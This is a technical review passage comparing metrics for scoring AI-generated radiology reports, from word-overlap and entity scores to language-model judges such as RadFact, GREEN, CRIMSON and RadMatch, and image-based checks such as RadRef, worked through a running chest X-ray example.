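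On a plausible reading of the running example, the reference has eight entities (small, left, pleural, effusion, pneumothorax, heart, size, normal) and the draft has nine (pleural, effusion, pneumothorax, old, right, rib, fracture, cardiomegaly, unchanged). Only "pleural" and the absent pneumothorax match. The effusion doesn't match because it is present in one report and absent in the other. Entity F1 is 2 × 2 / (8 + 9), or 0.24. No relations match, so RadGraph F1 is about 0.12.

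This handles negation and, in part, location, but it still counts a synonym as a different entity. Extraction errors also lower the score. Alzughaibi (2026), in *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, puts the extractor's own F1 at 0.73 to 0.82, so a faithful report worded differently from the reference would probably score below 1. Alzughaibi concludes that no faithful report can reach 1, but a word-for-word copy would, because the extractor would make the same errors on both texts.

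Alzughaibi also tested whether BERTScore and RadGraph F1 rise together, using drafts by a model called RadVLM for 3,000 X-rays from the Indiana collection. The two scores were only weakly related. When the impression scored one standard deviation higher on BERTScore, the findings scored only about 0.03 higher on RadGraph F1, where the mean was 0.25. The link may be weak partly because each metric scored a different section of the report, but a fluent impression was still a poor guide to how well the findings scored.

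*RaTEScore* (2024) combines the two ideas. It extracts entities of five types (anatomy, abnormality, disease, and the denied forms of the last two) and pairs each with the most similar entity in the other report, so "lung" can match "pulmonary". If the types differ, as they do for a present and a denied effusion, a penalty reduces the similarity. The final score is an F1 that combines two weighted averages of these similarities, one for each direction of matching. A pair of abnormalities counts for more than a pair of normal findings, so RaTEScore is an exception to the rule that all errors weigh the same. However, the weight depends on the type of entity, not on the danger to the patient.

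### Predicting the number of errors

RadCliQ turns several of these scores into an estimate of how many errors a radiologist would count. It comes from Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating progress in automatic chest X-ray radiology report generation*, and its weights come from a linear regression on the ReXVal annotations. An early version used only BLEU and RadGraph F1:

predicted errors = 1.642 − 0.559 × BLEU − 0.526 × RadGraph F1

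The RadCliQ formula uses each score as a number of standard deviations above or below its mean. It predicts 1.64 errors for an average report and about 0.56 for a report one standard deviation better on both scores. At two standard deviations better, it predicts −0.53 errors, which is impossible as a count, so the output is better for ranking reports than for counting errors. The later version adds BERTScore and CheXbert similarity. The public code, *rajpurkarlab/CXR-Report-Metric* (2023), moved to RadCliQ-v1 in May 2023, so a RadCliQ figure is hard to interpret without its version.

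RadCliQ's regression can reweight the four scores it combines, but it can't add information they lack. If changing "apical" to "basal" hardly changes those scores, it hardly changes RadCliQ. The early version was also fitted to predict the total number of errors, which counts a missed pneumothorax and a misplaced comment about a worn spine equally.

### Cases from a vendor's report

In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) list scores for individual drafts beside a clinician's verdict on whether a radiologist would accept them. They work for Harrison.ai, which makes the model HR1.5+, and they use the cases to argue for their own scoring method. The sample is therefore not neutral, but the arithmetic is still instructive.

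| Draft | Acceptable? | BLEU | ROUGE-L | RadGraph F1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neck: "Cervical spondylosis" | Yes | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.819 |
| Shoulder: "Cannot be determined from this image" | No | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.819 |
| Chest: full draft by HR1.5+ | Yes | 0.054 | 0.199 | 0.184 | 0.855 |
| Chest: full draft by MedGemma-27B | No | 0.048 | 0.187 | 0.017 | 0.843 |
| Pelvis: full draft by HR1.5+ | Yes | 0.102 | 0.345 | 0.275 | 0.899 |
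| Pelvis: "Pelvic asymmetry" | No | 0.000 | 0.038 | 0.000 | 0.812 |

The answer "cervical spondylosis" (wear in the spine of the neck) is the right diagnosis, but all three matching scores are zero because the reference describes the wear at length without using either word. A low score is partly fair, since the answer omits a slipped vertebra and possible pressure on the nerves, but a refusal to answer gets the same four numbers.

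The two chest drafts describe the same X-ray. MedGemma's draft denies an effusion that the reference reports, yet its BERTScore differs from the acceptable draft's by only 0.012. Mall and colleagues conclude that none of the conventional scores reliably distinguishes a correct report from a wrong one. But in their own results, RadGraph F1 is ten times higher for the acceptable chest draft, and in the pelvis pair even ROUGE-L is much higher for the better draft. The clinician's verdict isn't a strict test of support either, since the accepted chest draft reports effusions on both sides and the reference reports one only on the right.

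### Rephrased reports and injected errors

*CTEST-METRIC* (Sharma, Bejar and colleagues, 2026) more systematically tested eight scores on chest CT reports from CT-RATE: BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR (a word-overlap score that counts synonyms as matches), BERTScore, RadGraph F1, RaTEScore, GREEN and CRG, which compares labels and adjusts for how common each one is.

In one experiment, Sharma and colleagues had the language model Llama 3.1 8B rephrase draft reports from seven models without changing the medical content, then scored them again. A good score should hardly change. The text-similarity scores, among which they include BERTScore, fell by between 1% and 49%, depending on the score and the model. RadGraph F1 was even less stable, with changes from −42% to +69%. GREEN and CRG changed least.

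In the other experiment, the same language model inserted one, two or several errors into the reference reports, and the researchers compared each altered report with its original. This time, a good metric should give a lower score.

| Score | One error | Two errors | Several errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | −0.08 | −0.13 | −0.61 |
| RadGraph F1 | −0.09 | −0.16 | −0.40 |
| BERTScore | Not given | Not given | −0.02 |

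BERTScore fell the least of the eight metrics, by 0.02. The drop probably looks smaller than it is, because unadjusted BERTScores are concentrated in a narrow band near the top of the scale. The refusal to answer in the Harrison.ai cases scored 0.819, so 0.02 may be about a tenth of the range used in practice. Even so, that is a small drop for a report with several errors.

A single error lowered even the two most sensitive scores by less than a tenth of a point. Rephrasing can change RadGraph F1 by much more than that in relative terms, so a small difference between two models may come from their wording. Stability under rephrasing isn't enough, since CRG, one of the two most stable scores, correlated negatively with clinicians' ratings. The results also depend on the quality of the edits, which nobody independently checked. Some of the "rephrased" drafts may have changed meaning. Most of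 the injected errors named the wrong side or reversed a negation, so the results are less informative about errors in severity or measurements.

### Why papers still report them

Mall and colleagues have a low opinion of BLEU, ROUGE-L and other established scores, but include them in their results tables for consistency with earlier papers. *ReXrank* (2024), a public leaderboard that started with 16 models, also lists BLEU-2, BERTScore and RadGraph F1 alongside newer scores. Researchers who want to show progress over a 2021 model often have only its published BLEU and CheXbert F1 for comparison. *RadSight* (2026), by contrast, omits BLEU and ROUGE because they treat a negation like any other word, but keeps label F1 and RaTEScore.

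BLEU is also cheap to run because it needs no radiologist or graphics processor, and it always gives the same score for the same two texts. Xu and colleagues list expense, inconsistent output and patient privacy among the drawbacks of scoring with large commercial language models. A score like BLEU is adequate for checking every few hours whether a model in training has started to produce nonsense.

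However, scores with the same name may not be comparable, because they can be calculated differently. Xu and colleagues scored the findings CheXagent generated for the MIMIC-CXR test set with three variants of RadGraph F1, which differ in how strictly entities and relations have to match, and got 26.8, 24.2 and 17.4 out of 100. BERTScore varies with the underlying language model and with whether the result is rescaled against a baseline. Model rankings can also depend on which score is used. Of the six models that Xu and colleagues compared on generating findings for the same test set, CheXagent had the highest RadGraph F1 and the lowest BERTScore.

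## How do language models check each statement against a reference report?

Word and label scores go wrong mainly because they don't compare meanings. A large language model can recognise "minor fluid around the left lung" as a small left pleural effusion. Researchers therefore now use such models as judges, which either check whether one report supports a statement from the other or count the errors in a draft.

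In most of these methods, a language model splits the generated report and the reference report into statements. It then pairs each statement with its counterpart in the other report, or checks it against the other report as a whole. The model classifies the differences, for example as a false finding, an omission or a finding on the wrong side of the body, and a formula turns the results into a score. Some methods do nearly all of this in a single call to the model, while others use a separate call for each step.

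### What the split removes

Splitting a report into statements limits what the later steps can detect. In their method, RadFact, Bannur and colleagues tell GPT-4 to break a sentence like "No lobar consolidation, effusion, or pneumothorax is detected" into three statements, and to leave out recommendations, comments on image quality and clinical interpretation. Splitting the reports in the MIMIC-CXR validation set this way removed more than 96% of the mentions of pneumonia. This is defensible, since radiologists infer pneumonia from a hazy patch in the lung rather than seeing it directly. However, if a draft wrongly suggests pneumonia, the split will usually remove the suggestion before RadFact scores the draft.

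*RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites each report as sentences that name one anatomical site and one finding, and removes all comparisons with earlier scans. It therefore can't check the phrase "unchanged from the prior study" in the running example. CRIMSON removes every normal finding because radiologists differ so much in how many they write down.

### RadFact: entailment in both directions

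RadFact tests whether one report entails each statement in the other, meaning that the statement must be true if the report is. The judge, Llama 3 70B, gets ten worked examples, all the statements from one report and a single statement from the other. It lists the sentences that support the statement and then answers "entailment" or "not entailment". Bannur and colleagues found that asking for the evidence before the answer improved the results. The two scores are

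logical precision = generated statements that the reference entails / all generated statements

logical recall = reference statements that the generated report entails / all reference statements

In the running example, the reference is "Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Heart size is normal." The draft is "No pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. Old right rib fracture. Cardiomegaly, unchanged from the prior study." "No pneumothorax" is the only statement in either report that the other entails, so precision is again 1/4 and recall is again 1/3.

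RadFact checks entailment in both directions because entailment isn't symmetric. "Small left pleural effusion" entails "left pleural effusion", but not the reverse, so a draft that leaves out "small" loses recall but not precision. Likewise, "bilateral pleural effusions" entails a left effusion, but only a left and a right effusion together entail "bilateral".

Each answer is yes or no, so an effusion on the wrong side, an invented tumour and a real rib fracture that the reference report omits all lower precision by the same amount. The language model also makes mistakes. In a test by Bannur and colleagues, Llama 3 classified 92.0% of statements correctly and GPT-4 93.2%. Scoring a report takes six or seven decisions on average, so if the mistakes were independent, Llama 3 would make at least one in about four reports in ten. This error rate is tolerable for an average over thousands of reports,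 but it makes the score of any single report unreliable.

### Counting errors: GREEN and VERT

*FineRadScore* (Huang, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus list the fewest line-by-line changes that would turn the draft into the reference, with a severity rating for each. The invented draft needs three changes: rewrite the lines about the effusion and the heart, and delete the fracture. The list is easy to check, but its length depends partly on editing style. Where a radiologist deleted one line and inserted another, GPT-4 often rewrote the line in one step.

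Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, count errors instead of edits. Their judge compares the two reports in one pass, counts the findings that match and sorts the errors into the six ReXVal categories, with significant and insignificant errors counted separately. Then

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

The score is 0 if nothing matches, and insignificant errors don't affect it.

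The invented draft has one matching finding, the absent pneumothorax, and four errors by ReXVal's categories. If the judge considers only the missed effusion significant, the GREEN score is 0.50. If it also considers the false cardiomegaly significant, the score is 0.33, and if it considers all four errors significant, the score is 0.20. The score depends heavily on which errors count as significant, and radiologists agree less about significance than about which errors exist.

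GREEN's judgments of which errors are significant also come from a language model. Hospitals often can't send patient reports to a commercial service, so Ostmeier and colleagues trained a model of about seven billion parameters that can run locally. They had GPT-4 annotate 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports and trained the smaller model to reproduce its answers. Some pairs were random, and others came from shuffling sentences, altering details, finding similar reports or drafting a report from the image. In 10,000 pairs held back for testing, GPT-4 counted an average of 3.1 significant errors and 0.15 insignificant ones per pair. By contrast, the radiologists who marked MetricEval-BodyCT rated 29% of errors significant. GPT-4 evidently tended to rate errors as significant, although the two sets contain very different reports.

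GREEN also writes a sentence about each error, and a program groups similar sentences across a whole test set. In a sample summary, the typical false finding is a "small right pleural effusion", so a developer knows what to look for. Corbière and colleagues object that these free-text explanations aren't linked to specific sentences in either report, so a reader has to search for the source of each error.

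Ostmeier and colleagues tested whether the counting and the formula improved agreement with radiologists. GPT-4 agreed with radiologists in 23% of cases when it chose the better of two drafts directly, and in 68% when it counted matches and errors and the formula made the choice. But random choice would have matched the radiologists about half the time, so something in the prompt or the answer format probably lowered GPT-4's agreement in the direct comparison.

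Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, introduce VERT, whose judge produces GREEN's error counts and also gives an overall accuracy score directly. With most of the models they tried, the direct score matched radiologists' judgements more closely than GREEN's formula did. Telling the judge to apply a weighted formula or a fixed rubric usually reduced this agreement. However, nobody can recompute a direct score from the error counts. Bologna and colleagues also found that judges tend to miscount particular kinds of error, such as omissions, even when their overall scores are reasonable. This is a problem for measuring faithfulness, which requires separating false statements from omissions.

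### CRIMSON: age, indication and severity

Matching normal statements can inflate a GREEN score. Suppose a reference report has nine normal statements and one abnormal finding, and the draft reproduces only the normal statements. If the judge counts each of them as a match, the draft's GREEN score is 9/10 even though it misses the only abnormal finding. Baharoon and colleagues designed CRIMSON to prevent this by scoring only abnormal findings.

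CRIMSON's judge, GPT-5.2, receives the two reports, the patient's age and the indication. It assigns each abnormal finding one of the four significance levels that Baharoon and colleagues also used for RadPref. Urgent findings have a weight of 1, actionable but non-urgent findings 0.5, findings that need no action 0.25, and expected or benign findings 0. Calcium in the aorta can therefore have a weight of 0 in a 75-year-old and 0.5 in a 25-year-old.

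When a finding appears in both reports, the judge looks for errors in eight attributes: location, severity, shape, measurements, certainty, too cautious a diagnosis, too confident a diagnosis, and change over time. Each significant attribute error adds a penalty of 0.5. The credit for a matched finding with weight w and total penalty p is

credit = w × w / (w + p)

and the score for the whole draft is

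S = (total credit − total weight of false findings) / total weight of the reference's abnormal findings

If S is negative, CRIMSON replaces it with −A / (1 + A), where A is the total weight of false findings minus the total credit. This keeps the score above −1 however many false findings a draft contains. If the reference has no abnormal findings, a draft that also has none scores 1.

When the reference contains an abnormality with nonzero weight, a report that calls everything normal scores 0. Baharoon and colleagues assume that a radiologist without an AI draft would start from a normal template like this and add the abnormal findings. On that assumption, a negative score means that the draft would probably take more work to correct than the template.

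One draft in the previous section turned the small left effusion into a large right one and still got a perfect label F1. If the effusion has a weight of 0.5, CRIMSON's penalties for size and side reduce the credit to 0.5 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.17, so the score is 0.33. The longer invented draft has no matching abnormal findings and scores much lower. If cardiomegaly has a weight of 0.5 and the old fracture 0.25, A is 0.75 and the score is −0.43.

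Because CRIMSON discards normal statements, a draft that wrongly denies an effusion gets the same score as one that doesn't mention it, although the denial is more misleading. CRIMSON also gives expected or benign findings zero weight, so a model can falsely report a worn spine in every elderly patient without lowering its score. That may be reasonable in a measure of clinical usefulness, but it leaves unsupported statements uncounted.

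The fixed penalty also lowers the score less when the mistake involves a more urgent finding. If the only finding is a moderate effusion and the draft puts it on the wrong side, the score is 0.50. If the only finding is a tension pneumothorax, which is urgent, the same mistake gives 0.67, because the penalty of 0.5 is smaller relative to the finding's weight of 1. Yet a doctor who trusted that report might try to release the trapped air from the wrong side of the chest.

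Baharoon and colleagues also wrote 30 test cases, called RadJudge, for which three cardiothoracic radiologists agreed on how the candidate reports should rank. CRIMSON ranked the reports correctly in all 30 cases, and GREEN did so in 10. The same team designed CRIMSON and the cases, so this result mainly confirms that the metric does what they intended.

### RadMatch: pairing findings before grading them

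CRIMSON's judge extracts, matches and grades the findings in one call, and nothing checks that it has covered all of them. RadMatch separates these steps and stores the result of each, so a reader can trace every error to a pair of findings.

In the extraction step, a language model reads each report separately and records every finding, including normal ones. Each record contains the finding's status (normal or abnormal), wording, side, any change over time, any measurements and an urgency tier (critical, urgent, notable or routine). "Notable" covers anything that needs follow-up, such as a 7 mm gallbladder polyp. "Routine" covers minor normal statements and findings too small to follow up.

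In the matching step, the model groups findings that describe the same abnormality in the same organ. A group can contain several findings from either report, so "bilateral effusions" can match a separate left and right effusion. A program then checks that every finding is in a group or on the list of unmatched findings, and runs the model again if any are missing.

Unlike RadMatch, RadSEM forbids pairing contradictory statements, such as "effusion" and "no effusion". Both statements remain unmatched, so one lowers precision and the other lowers recall. Yang and colleagues wanted to prevent contradictions from earning credit for similar wording. In their test of 599 reports, RadSEM scored a rewording with the same meaning above one with the opposite meaning in 597 cases. RadSEM also gives partial credit when one statement is broader than the other or lacks some detail. Fixed code, rather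 than the language model, calculates the final score, an F1 that gives abnormal findings more weight than normal ones.

In the grading step, RadMatch compares the findings in each group on ten attributes: status, location, laterality, extent, grade (severity), appearance, diagnosis, certainty, comparison and measurement. Simple rules handle status and laterality and flag differences in size or change over time. The judge grades the flagged differences and the remaining attributes. A difference is major if it would change the patient's treatment or follow-up, and minor if the draft is partly right.

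Corbière and colleagues illustrate the method with a scan ordered to rule out a pulmonary embolism, so the missing statement about it is critical.

| Reference | Draft | Result | Significant error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pulmonary embolism | Not mentioned | Missing, critical | Yes |
| Moderate pulmonary oedema | No pulmonary oedema | Incorrect, urgent | Yes |
| Moderate bilateral pleural effusions | Small right and moderate left effusions | Partly correct | No |
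| Mild cardiomegaly | Mild cardiomegaly | Correct | No |
| Worsening wear in the thoracic spine | Stable wear in the thoracic spine | Routine difference | No |
| Not mentioned | Right middle lobe pneumonia | Unsupported, urgent | Yes |

The main score, sER, is the number of significant errors:

sER = number of errors whose tier is critical, urgent or notable

The draft in the table has an sER of 3. An error in a matched group takes the highest tier of the findings involved. "No pulmonary oedema" would be routine by itself, but the error is urgent because the oedema in the reference is urgent.

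These rules give three errors in the running example: the denied effusion, the false cardiomegaly and the rib fracture. The effusion and the cardiomegaly would probably be classed as notable and the old fracture as routine, so the sER would be 2. ReXVal's categories gave four errors because "unchanged from the prior study" counted as a separate error. RadMatch treats that phrase as an attribute of the heart finding, which is already counted as an error.

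### Auditing RadMatch's decisions

To test RadMatch's individual decisions, Corbière and colleagues had three radiologists review 20 studies each, mostly CT scans, with drafts from 13 models and six normal templates. The radiologists saw the two reports and confirmed or corrected each of RadMatch's 1,091 decisions. They confirmed 98.5% of the matches, 99.4% of the decisions that there was no error, and 93.6% of the errors it had counted.

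The radiologists agreed much less with RadMatch's ratings of which errors were significant. Of 100 errors that RadMatch rated significant, they kept 75 as significant, downgraded 21 to insignificant and removed the other four. They upgraded only ten errors to significant, so RadMatch tends to overrate how serious errors are. Even so, its count of significant errors was within one of the radiologists' corrected count in 88% of studies.

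These percentages probably make RadMatch look slightly more accurate than it is, because the radiologists saw its answer before giving their own, and people tend to accept a plausible answer they are shown. Only one radiologist reviewed each study, so the audit can't show how often another radiologist would have made the same corrections.

Splitting the work into steps doesn't by itself make the counts more accurate. When Corbière and colleagues asked the same judge for the number of significant errors in a single call, it agreed with radiologists about as well as it did with separate steps. The extra steps do produce a record that someone can check. A developer who sees only a count of three errors can't tell whether the model is reporting pneumonia that isn't there or missing emboli.

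### Jev: contradicted or not addressed

Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, returns a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, which makes it cheap to run. In *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) first have a small language model split the reports into statements, with instructions to preserve negation, uncertainty, side, severity, measurements and comparisons. They then ask Jev whether the other report supports each statement, with "supported", "contradicted" and "not addressed" as the possible answers.

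The discrepancy score adds up the probabilities:

E = sum over generated statements of (P(contradicted) + P(not addressed)) + sum over reference statements of P(not addressed)

In the running example, the reference contradicts "No pleural effusion" and "Cardiomegaly", and it doesn't address the rib fracture. If Jev assigns full confidence to each answer, the generated statements contribute 3. The reference statements contribute 0 because the draft addresses all three, though it gets two wrong. The formula leaves out contradictions on the reference side to avoid counting the denied effusion twice. If the draft had omitted the effusion, the reference side would have contributed 1 for it.

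RadFact groups "contradicted" and "not addressed" together as "not entailment", but they are different kinds of evidence. If the reference contradicts a statement, the two reports can't both be right, and the error is usually in the draft. If the reference doesn't address a statement, the statement may be an invention or a real finding that the radiologist left out, and the text alone isn't enough to tell which.

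Counting contradicted statements separately from unaddressed ones gives a range for faithfulness. The reference supports one of the draft's four statements, contradicts two and doesn't address one. If what the reference states is correct, between 1/4 and 2/4 of the draft's statements are true. The image does show the rib fracture, which the reference doesn't address, so the true share is 2/4. RadFact's logical precision gives only the lower end of the range, 1/4.

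Jev's score doesn't use this distinction for generated statements, because it adds the two probabilities with equal weight. Huang and colleagues tried halving the weight of unaddressed statements in both directions. On RadEvalX this moved the score somewhat closer to the radiologists' counts, but they found the setting by trying nine combinations on the same data.

In a separate test on ReXErr, a version of Jev with seven questions detected reversed findings well. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen altered sentence gets a more suspicious score than an unaltered one, was 0.977 for sentences that wrongly denied a finding. Jev rarely flagged repeated text, which is the right behaviour for a measure of faithfulness. On whole reports, Jev agreed with radiologists about as well with one question per statement as with seven. The judgements cost less than three US cents per hundred pairs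 of reports, not counting the cost of splitting the reports into statements.

The score is not a literal error count, though. Among the RadEvalX reports that the seven-question version scored worst, the score averaged 8.53, while radiologists had counted an average of 5.30 errors.

A single question also doesn't show which part of a statement is wrong. Huang and colleagues describe another method, AtomiMed, that separates facts about a disease from facts about its attributes and tests both with questions in each direction. A draft can then get credit for correctly reporting an effusion even if it gives the wrong size.

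### BRACE: checking the report and a citation

Some AI systems cite a source for their statements, such as an article on the radiology reference site Radiopaedia. Such a statement may not fit the patient, or the cited text may not support it. In *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026) train models they call verifiers to check for both problems. Their method, BRACE, builds the training examples from existing radiology reports and reference text.

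The table applies the idea to the statement "cardiomegaly is absent".

| Patient's report | Cited text | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| Normal heart size | A sentence describing no cardiomegaly | Accept |
| Cardiomegaly | The same sentence | Reject, the report contradicts the statement |
| Normal heart size | A sentence on another subject | Reject, the citation doesn't support the statement |

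The two patients with the same citation form a patient pair. Their examples share the same statement and citation and differ only in the report. Patient pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the verifier scores the supported example higher, with ties counted as half. A verifier that ignores the report gives both examples the same score, so its accuracy is exactly 0.5.

The usual tests don't detect this failure. Researchers remove the citation or swap it for another, leave the patient's report unchanged, and check whether the verifier's performance drops. A verifier that uses only the citation will do much worse without it, so it passes. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues showed this with a simple word-frequency program that never receives the report. It passed both tests, and its AUROC of 0.966 on the main test set was higher than any of the five large language models they tried without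 extra training.

Verifiers can learn this behavior in training. If no training statement contradicts the report, the verifier can get every answer right from the statement and citation alone. To measure the effect, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues set each verifier's threshold so that it accepted 90% of properly supported examples, then tested it on statements from ReXErr. Verifiers trained with BRACE accepted an average of 23.9% of the AI-written statements that the patient's report contradicted. Those trained without contradicted examples accepted 83.0%, although they too had passed the usual tests.

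ReXErr's errors are artificial, and real drafts were harder. For statements by six report-writing models, the verifiers trained with BRACE accepted between 27% and 58% of those that the report contradicted, depending on the verifier. The large language models without extra training had the opposite weakness. They checked the report fairly well but accepted 83% of ReXErr statements that agreed with the report and had an unsupporting citation. (That this is also 0.830 is a coincidence.)

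BRACE's check of the report is better validated than its check of the citation. Two radiologists each agreed with about 96% of its automatic labels for what a report says about a finding. But in samples of the supporting sentences, they jointly confirmed only 19% of those BRACE had selected from Radiopaedia and 75% of those a language model had written. BRACE also covers only seven findings and labels each as either present or absent, so it can't detect when a report puts an effusion on the wrong side. It treats any finding that the radiologist's impression doesn't mention as absent.

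Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues suggest that verifiers like these could check AI statements before clinicians read them. That could work for a system that answers questions about an X-ray after a radiologist has reported it, but not for the first draft of the report, because there is nothing yet to compare the draft with. RadFact, GREEN, VERT, CRIMSON, RadMatch, RadSEM and the Jev method have the same limitation, since they all need a radiologist's report and none of them uses the image. They are useful for comparing models on old cases, but a radiologist can't use them to check whether an effusion described in the draft for a new X-ray is real.

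## How can a statement be checked against the image itself?

Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) point out in *RadRef* that a draft for a new X-ray can't be checked against the radiologist's report, because that report is what the system is supposed to draft. They add that even when a reference report exists, comparing the two texts can't reveal a small nodule that both the radiologist and the model overlooked. In the running example, the comparison instead counts a real rib fracture as an error because the radiologist left it out.

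A check against the image could in principle get both cases right. Several research groups have built such checks, all for chest X-rays. The checks differ mainly in where they get their evidence about the image.

### RadRef: comparing claims with an image model's answers

RadRef needs the X-ray, the draft and the indication. It works through a fixed list of 69 findings from Chest ImaGenome, a chest X-ray dataset. For each finding, it puts two opposite questions to MedGemma-27B, a larger version of Google's open medical model. For an effusion they are "Is pleural effusion present in the chest X-ray?" and "Is the chest X-ray free of pleural effusion?" If p and a are the probabilities that the model answers yes to each, then

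I = (p + 1 − a) / 2

A model that tends to answer yes to everything gives similar values for p and a, so I stays near 0.5 and the finding counts as uncertain.

A second model, RadVLM-7B, then writes five free descriptions of the X-ray without a prompt about any particular finding. If c is the share of the five that mention the finding, the final estimate, which Schwartz and colleagues call the image belief, is

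b = max(I, c)

The descriptions can therefore raise the belief but never lower it. This helps catch omissions, but a false finding that RadVLM-7B repeats will look better supported than it is.

GPT-4o-mini reads the draft and marks each finding as asserted, denied or not mentioned. "Possible effusion" counts as an assertion, and "lungs are clear" counts as a denial of every finding it excludes. RadRef treats an assertion as a forecast of 1, a denial as a forecast of 0 and silence as a forecast of 1/2. It grades the forecast q with the Brier score, which is the expected squared error:

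error = b × (1 − q)² + (1 − b) × q²

Silence always has an error of 1/4. An assertion has an error of 1 − b and a denial has an error of b. Each claim's score is the amount by which it improves on silence, so

assertion: b − 3/4

denial: 1/4 − b

not mentioned: 0

An assertion gains credit only if the belief is above 3/4, and a denial only if it is below 1/4. Between those values, saying nothing scores best.

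In the running example, the draft denies the small left effusion. Suppose MedGemma-27B gives p = 0.70 and a = 0.20, so I is 0.75, and four of the five descriptions mention an effusion, so c is 0.80. The belief is the larger of I and c, 0.80. "No pleural effusion" scores 0.25 − 0.80 = −0.55. A draft that reported the effusion would score 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05, and one that didn't mention it would score 0.

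RadRef then multiplies this score by two factors:

weight = t² × max(c, |2b − 1|)

shrinkage = √|b − 1/2|

Here t is the finding's relevance to the indication, from 1 for a finding the doctor ordered the X-ray to look for down to 0.1 for an unrelated one. The shrinkage factor reduces the effect of findings the image model is unsure about. If the effusion is directly relevant, its weight is 0.80 and its shrinkage factor is 0.55. The denial then contributes −0.24 to the total, and a correct assertion would contribute 0.02.

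The program adds up the contributions and divides by the highest total that any set of claims could have reached for that X-ray before shrinkage. The effusion adds 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 to this divisor whether or not the draft mentions it. A draft that omits a finding therefore gets no separate penalty, but it misses some of the available credit.

Schwartz and colleagues give a real case in which the belief in a pleural effusion was also 0.80. The radiologist's report included an effusion, but MAIRA-2's did not. MAIRA-2's report also described the mediastinum (the space between the lungs) as widened, and the belief in that finding was 0.36. Across all findings, the radiologist's report scored 0.20 and MAIRA-2's scored 0.04.

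A separate score, RadRef-FF, counts only false findings, defined as assertions with a belief below 1/4. The count is given a minus sign so that higher is better. The widened mediastinum lowers MAIRA-2's main score but isn't counted here, because its belief of 0.36 is above the threshold.

RadRef checks only whether a finding is present, so "large right pleural effusion" gets the same credit as "small left pleural effusion". The phrase "unchanged from the prior study" doesn't affect the score, and neither does any finding that isn't on the list.

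### How closely RadRef matches radiologists

Schwartz and colleagues compared pairs of candidate reports for the same X-ray from ReXVal. When RadRef gave the two reports different scores, it ranked them in the same order as the radiologists 73.1% of the time. The figures for GREEN, RadFact and CRIMSON, which use the reference report, were 73.9%, 72.6% and 76.9%. But RadRef gave different scores to only 61.8% of the pairs. Counting each tie as half right lowers its agreement to 64.3%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

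ReXVal is an awkward test for a score like RadRef. If a candidate report mentions a real fracture that the reference report omits, its RadRef score should rise, but ReXVal counts the mention as an error.

To test whether the X-ray affected the result, Schwartz and colleagues rescored the reports with other patients' X-rays, in 20 random rearrangements. Agreement with the right X-rays was 4.1 standard deviations above the average with the wrong ones. This shows that RadRef depends on the image, but such a score can still get many findings wrong.

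Their reader study is more informative, because its two radiologists looked at the X-rays. It covered 100 MIMIC-CXR studies, each with the original radiologist's report and one draft by either MAIRA-2 or LLaVA-Rad. The readers saw each study's two reports in random order, without labels, and marked the omissions and false findings in all 200 reports.

RadRef did fairly well on omissions. When it ranked the two reports on each X-ray, its tau_b with the radiologists' average count was 0.295, compared with 0.386 between the two radiologists themselves. Both figures are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.10 to 0.47 and 0.20 to 0.55. RadRef comes close to a second radiologist partly because the radiologists didn't agree very much with each other.

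False findings were harder. The next table compares only the 100 generated drafts, across patients. It gives the percentage of pairs of drafts that each method ranked in the same order as the reader, where chance is 50%.

| Ranking by | Omissions, reader 1 | Omissions, reader 2 | False findings, reader 1 | False findings, reader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadRef | 64.1 | 53.0 | 50.1 | 51.9 |
| RadRef-FF | Not applicable | Not applicable | 53.4 | 61.7 |
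| CRIMSON | 63.1 | 49.2 | 75.8 | 76.0 |
| The other reader | 65.6 | 62.7 | 71.0 | 57.5 |

RadRef's main score was no better than chance at ranking drafts by their false findings, the errors that matter most for faithfulness. RadRef-FF was a little better. CRIMSON, which uses the radiologist's report but not the image, did much better than both. RadRef-FF did better when it compared the radiologist's report with the draft for the same X-ray, with a tau_b of 0.29. Counting the findings each report asserts gave 0.15.

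Part of the problem may be that the readers and RadRef-FF define false findings differently. The readers also counted cases where a report called an abnormal structure normal, while RadRef-FF counts only assertions of abnormalities. But the image beliefs are probably the larger problem. In a wider set of 500 studies, 23.4% of the radiologists' own reports scored lower than an empty report, which gets zero.

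### Matching a statement to a region

A model can also mark each finding's location on the image, so that someone can check the location as well as the words. MAIRA-2 can do this by writing the corner coordinates of one or more boxes after a sentence. RadFact, the entailment method from the previous section, also scores these boxes. A statement passes if at least half of the pixels in its boxes fall inside the boxes that radiologists drew for the supporting reference statements. Grounding precision is the share that pass among statements that have boxes and are supported by the reference. Spatial precision is the share of all statements with boxes that are both supported and pass.

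| Test set | Grounding precision | Spatial precision |
|---|---|---|
| GR-Bench (US hospitals) | 68.8% | 33.5% |
| PadChest-GR (Spain) | 80.2% | 37.1% |

Bannur and colleagues conclude that MAIRA-2 often attaches boxes to incorrect sentences. Dividing the second column by the first gives the share of sentences with boxes that the reference supported, about 49% on GR-Bench and 46% on PadChest-GR. On GR-Bench, the reference supported 74% of all sentences, with or without boxes. The share is lower for sentences with boxes because they describe abnormalities, while many of the others describe routine normal findings.

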